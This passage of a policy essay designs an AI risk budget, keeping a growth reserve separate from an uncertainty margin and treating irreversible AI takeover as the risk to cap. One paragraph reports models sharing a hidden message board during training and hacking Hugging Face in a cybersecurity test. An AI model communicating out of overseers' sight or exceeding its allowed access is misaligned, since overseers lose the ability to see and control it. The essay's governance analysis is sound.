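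If the ceiling applies to expected risk, the regulator can allocate 83.3 units. If it wants to guarantee that the true risk stays below the ceiling in either case, it can allocate only 33. It has to say which it is promising, or developers will assume the less strict one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, used the stricter meaning in an economic model of AI regulation, where a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds in every case the regulator cannot rule out.

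An expected-risk ceiling needs no margin if the probability estimate already includes the assessor's doubts. But assessors often add up only the dangers they have identified. Early in the space shuttle programme, analysts had identified only a small fraction of the risk that later experience revealed. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) therefore cautions against taking a new spacecraft's risk estimate at face value and comparing it with a threshold.

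### A published proposal with neither amount

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from AI Futures Project in August 2026, comes closest to setting a numerical ceiling on AI risk. The group forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. In the group's ideal arrangement, independent assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government would cap that risk, for example at a 1% chance per company per month of an irreversible AI takeover.

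The group assumed three companies and a total risk of about 40% over the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work. It called the monthly figure "enormously high", but thought even this might be hard to achieve. The proposal includes no reserve for new companies and no margin for errors in the estimates.

That omission could be serious. If three companies each carry an independent risk of 1% a month, their combined risk reaches 40% after 17 months.

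| | Estimates correct | True risk 20% higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies | 40% | 46% |
| Five companies | 57% | 64% |

All five companies could comply with the cap while the total rose well above the level that justified it. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the cap to about 0.6% each when the fourth and fifth companies arrived, or reserve room for them from the start.

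A related weakness of a monthly cap is that it lets risk accumulate. Gan calculated that a company could stay under the ceiling in his main scenario, about 4.9% a month, and still create a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. He noted that a budget for the whole period would limit that probability directly. Such a budget would also suit a growth reserve better, because the regulator could see how much risk earlier decisions had used.

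### Why growth should not use the margin

The sixth developer's risk is probably harder to estimate than the others', though the worked example assumed it was no harder. A new company has no safety record, and a new model may have abilities that existing tests don't measure. Gan separates the danger of having a model in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and growth adds both dangers.

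Suppose the 20% error still applies to the five existing developers, but the newcomer's true risk could be 50% above its estimate. The existing developers need 90 units, including their share of the margin. The newcomer can be allocated only 6.7 of the remaining 10 units, because 6.7 × 1.5 = 10.

New systems can also interact with old ones, for example by trading with them or attacking them. Banerjee and Raju's monitoring system covers a single AI system, but they listed interactions among several systems as another source of risk their framework could include. Five developers make 10 pairs and six make 15, so adding a sixth increases the number of developers by 20% and the number of pairs by 50%. Many pairs may be harmless, but the margin needed could grow faster than the allocations.

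A growth reserve for AI would face strong demand. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. AI Futures Project expects companies to try to persuade assessors that their systems are safe. Most people who would benefit from a larger uncertainty margin don't know it, so they have little reason to lobby for one.

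Mistakes in AI safety can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz described how OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training. The company discovered this only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A regulator with an unused margin would have seen no sign during those months that the margin was needed.

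#### No second attempt

A state that allows too much pollution in a river can measure the damage, tighten permits and often restore the water. AI Futures Project argues that checking afterwards doesn't work for existential risk, because a single failure is irreversible. Assessors under its proposal would therefore estimate each company's risk for a future period.

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the estimates are right, so the regulator would have to learn from near misses, failed safeguards and better tests. These can reveal a mistake in time, but only if the uncertainty margin has not been used up.

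This is probably the strongest reason to treat the AI margin differently from a river's, though it does not apply equally to every risk. A regulator can correct its estimates and try again after a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage, so it could reasonably hold a smaller margin against that kind of harm than against permanent loss of control.

### Estimates may be too rough for a budget

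Westover argues that AI risk assessment is not a mature science and that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects assessors to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies press to continue. Dangerous work could then get official approval, and a budget with two precise-looking reserves might make that approval more convincing.

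*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many companies measure marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, but choose different baselines. Suppose two companies each create 15 units of risk. One reports all 15, while the other compares its model with a rival's and reports only 2. Their entries add up to 17 units when the total is 30. A margin of ordinary size would not cover the missing 13 units, so a shared budget would first need a common baseline.

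This objection is partly right. No one can currently justify giving a developer 8.3 units instead of 10. AI Futures Project pointed out that METR's risk report on AI companies contains no numerical estimates, and Gan noted that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

But rough estimates are a reason to protect the margin by keeping it separate from the growth reserve. If the true risk could be ten times the estimates, a regulator that wanted a guarantee would allocate 10 units and hold 90 as a margin. If the two were merged, applicants would see those 90 units as available. Stelling and colleagues also criticised one company for leaving its risk tolerance vague, observing that it will operate with some tolerance whether or not it states one. Likewise, a regulator that allows a sixth developer is judging that the budget has enough room, even if the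 regulator gives no numbers.

#### Counting growth in compute

A regulator could limit growth in a unit it can measure, such as computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies then shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. They estimated that a 15% cap on that research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year.

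A limit like this could be used to manage the growth reserve while risk assessment improves. The regulator would decide how much computing power new and existing developers may use for such research. No company could get a larger share by arguing that its models are safer than they look, and the margin for uncertainty about risk would not be negotiable.

However, limiting computing power can also increase risk. In Gan's model, one set of limits lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing in the extra time, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to dangerous models for longer. A regulator would still need a rough estimate of risk to know whether its limits were helping.

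### Two amounts cost more than one

On a river, merging the growth reserve and the uncertainty margin can reduce the total amount held back by almost a fifth if growth and estimation errors are independent. In the AI example they are linked, because a 20% error requires 15 units of margin when allocations total 75 and 18 units when they total 90. The most margin is therefore needed when growth has been greatest, which removes part of the saving.

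A pool can also work if the regulator can take allocations back after discovering a mistake. This may be possible for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can switch it off. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download or somebody has stolen it. A regulator that tries pooling should at least exclude models it could not withdraw.

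A large margin has drawbacks, though. Gan modelled an AI company that has to keep its monthly risk below a ceiling and finish no more than 12 months late. The company doesn't know how much protection safety research will provide. Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements.

| Lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator must allow for | Cost of a policy that keeps both promises |
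| --- | --- |
| 50% of the expected level | No policy can keep both |
| 69% | 13% of the value of five years of AI services |
| 100% | 4.1% |

In this model, better evidence cuts the cost of the uncertainty margin by more than two-thirds. A regulator that finds its margin too costly should therefore fund research on how accurate its estimates are, which could justify a smaller margin. Merging the margin with the growth reserve would lower the cost without that evidence.

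#### Developers outside the budget

Holding back part of the risk budget can also reduce safety. Westover acknowledged that pausing for too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first. If a national regulator refuses a careful company and a careless foreign one takes its place, total risk may rise.

A state's pollution budget counts the phosphorus that reaches a river naturally, even though permits can't control it. A national AI regulator could similarly subtract its estimate of foreign risk before dividing the rest. If foreign developers create 20 of the 100 units, the regulator has 80 for domestic allocations and both reserves. It might have to change that estimate often, and domestic decisions could speed up or slow down the foreign developers. AI Futures Project suggests adjusting its risk target as China's behaviour becomes clearer. New information about China is a legitimate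 reason to revise the budget openly, but not to record a domestic company's expansion as a use of the uncertainty margin.

### Growth and error can look the same

Post-training enhancements make it hard to tell whether a model has improved or an earlier test understated what it could do. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, noted that these enhancements make current results hard to interpret and future ones hard to predict.

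A regulator could often separate growth from estimation error by requiring companies to keep a copy of each model as first assessed. Suppose a company's model had an estimated risk of 15 units in January. By July it has new tools, users have found better ways to prompt it, and its estimated risk is 19 units. Testers apply the July prompts to the January copy, without the new tools, and estimate 17 units. Of the 4-unit increase, 2 units are an error in the January estimate and 2 are growth.

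Growth and error won't always be this easy to separate. A new prompt may be dangerous only in combination with a new tool, and nobody can retest for a hazard that has no test. In doubtful cases, the regulator should count the increase against the growth reserve, because using that reserve to cover an error usually reduces only the room for growth. The company should have to show that an increase came from an error before the regulator counts it anywhere else, since the company knows more about its own changes.

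Responding correctly to the 2-unit increase matters more than charging it to the right part of the budget. If the January estimate was too low because of weak prompting, the estimates for the other four developers may be too low for the same reason, and the regulator should retest them. If the increase came from a new tool, the other estimates are unaffected unless those developers have added the tool too.

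### Nobody holds either amount

No organisation has the power to divide a total AI risk among companies. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the speed of AI progress across the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a framework OpenAI proposed for the US government looks like a list of obligations, but that its evaluations of severe risks and its independent audits both depend on prerequisites it doesn't state.

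This objection describes the present correctly, but it is a weaker reason not to design the budget, because governments have created such bodies for other dangerous technologies. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study by the European think tank CFG, found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) surveyed 166 experts on thresholds in general, not reserves. They generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also favoured several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, which is at least compatible with keeping a growth reserve separate from an uncertainty margin.

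Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed giving the US government power to block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supported the proposal. He thought the state of risk assessment made contested judgement calls unavoidable, but he still preferred the proposal to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. A body with that power could enforce a budget, but it would still need a total and rules for dividing it.

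Until such a body exists, a single company could keep the two amounts separate within its own risk tolerance. That would make its decisions easier to check but would not limit the combined risk from all companies.

### Rules for each draw

The rules below are inferences from the river budgets and the AI proposals, and nobody has tested them together on AI. The regulator would keep separate ledgers for growth and uncertainty and publish both balances. It would state in advance, for each kind of event, what triggers a change and who must approve it.

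| Event | What starts the change | Who approves it | Effect on the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New developer, stronger model or new use | An application before training or use | Licensing office | Growth reserve falls; allocation and margin rise |
| Estimate for an existing system proves too low | A retest, audit or incident | Safety office | Developer reduces the risk, or the growth reserve covers it and the added margin |
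| Uncounted source | A report from anyone | Safety office | As above, with a review of the inventory and margin |
| Margin is larger than necessary | New evidence about the accuracy of estimates | Safety office, after publishing the evidence | Margin falls; growth reserve rises |

Applications could fit into a process Amodei has already proposed, in which companies would complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. The margin needs a different approver, because a licensing office that has just promised room to an applicant has a reason to find the margin too large. Campos and colleagues recommended a similar separation inside companies, so that the executive responsible for the risk management process does not also decide whether to take risks.

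#### Charging growth for its own uncertainty

To cover a 20% error, the regulator in the example should start with 75 units allocated, 15 in the margin and 10 for growth, which swaps the sizes of the two original reserves. Each unit it grants takes 1.2 units from the growth reserve, 1 for the newcomer and 0.2 for the margin. The growth reserve runs out when the newcomer has 8.3 units and the margin has reached 16.7.

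A newcomer whose risk is harder to estimate would face a higher rate, such as 1.5 units for each unit granted. The higher rate would give it a reason to let outsiders test its models thoroughly. But the rate could also favour established companies, so the regulator should base it on evidence about the system, not on the company's age.

#### What counts as new evidence

The regulator should move units from the margin to the growth reserve only when it has evidence that its estimates are more accurate than it assumed. An application for more room, a competitor's progress or a year without a catastrophe would not qualify. Suppose repeated tests by independent teams show that actual risk exceeds the estimates by at most 10%, not 20%. With 83.3 units allocated, the margin can fall from 16.7 units to 8.3. The freed 8.3 units would cover another 7.6 units of allocations and their 10% margin.

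A regulator should require less proof to increase the margin than to reduce it. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, observed that scientific institutions are deliberately cautious about which evidence they accept, which can make them slow to reach the truth. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. A regulator that waited for a consensus before increasing its margin could act too late, whereas waiting before reducing it would mostly leave less room for growth.

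Cotra was also sympathetic to the argument that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, though she strongly disagreed with its proponents about the risk itself. A lower standard of proof for increases would give officials more discretion, and companies could reasonably ask for written reasons and a right of appeal. The increase should apply while an appeal is pending.

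#### A record of uncounted sources

Campos and colleagues proposed that each AI company keep a register of identified risks, with a responsible person, the level of risk before and after safeguards, and a plan of action. A regulator could add the date when each risk began, the date when someone discovered it, and the reason the original assessment missed it. The start date shows whether the risk is growth or an omission. Campos and colleagues warned that managers tend to filter out bad news, so people should be able to report an omission directly to the safety office.

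Suppose this record shows 6 units of risk from a type of theft that nobody had included when the budget opened. If no one can remove the risk quickly, the regulator takes 7.2 units from the growth reserve, which leaves 2.8. The largest newcomer it can then admit is 2.3 units.

If the omission also suggests that the true risk could be 30% above the estimates, the regulator can accept only 76.9 units of risk, but it now counts 81. It would have to close the growth reserve and make existing developers cut about 4 units. A developer that had already received a share of the reserve would probably object that it had done nothing wrong, so the regulator should write the possibility of such cuts into every allocation from the start.
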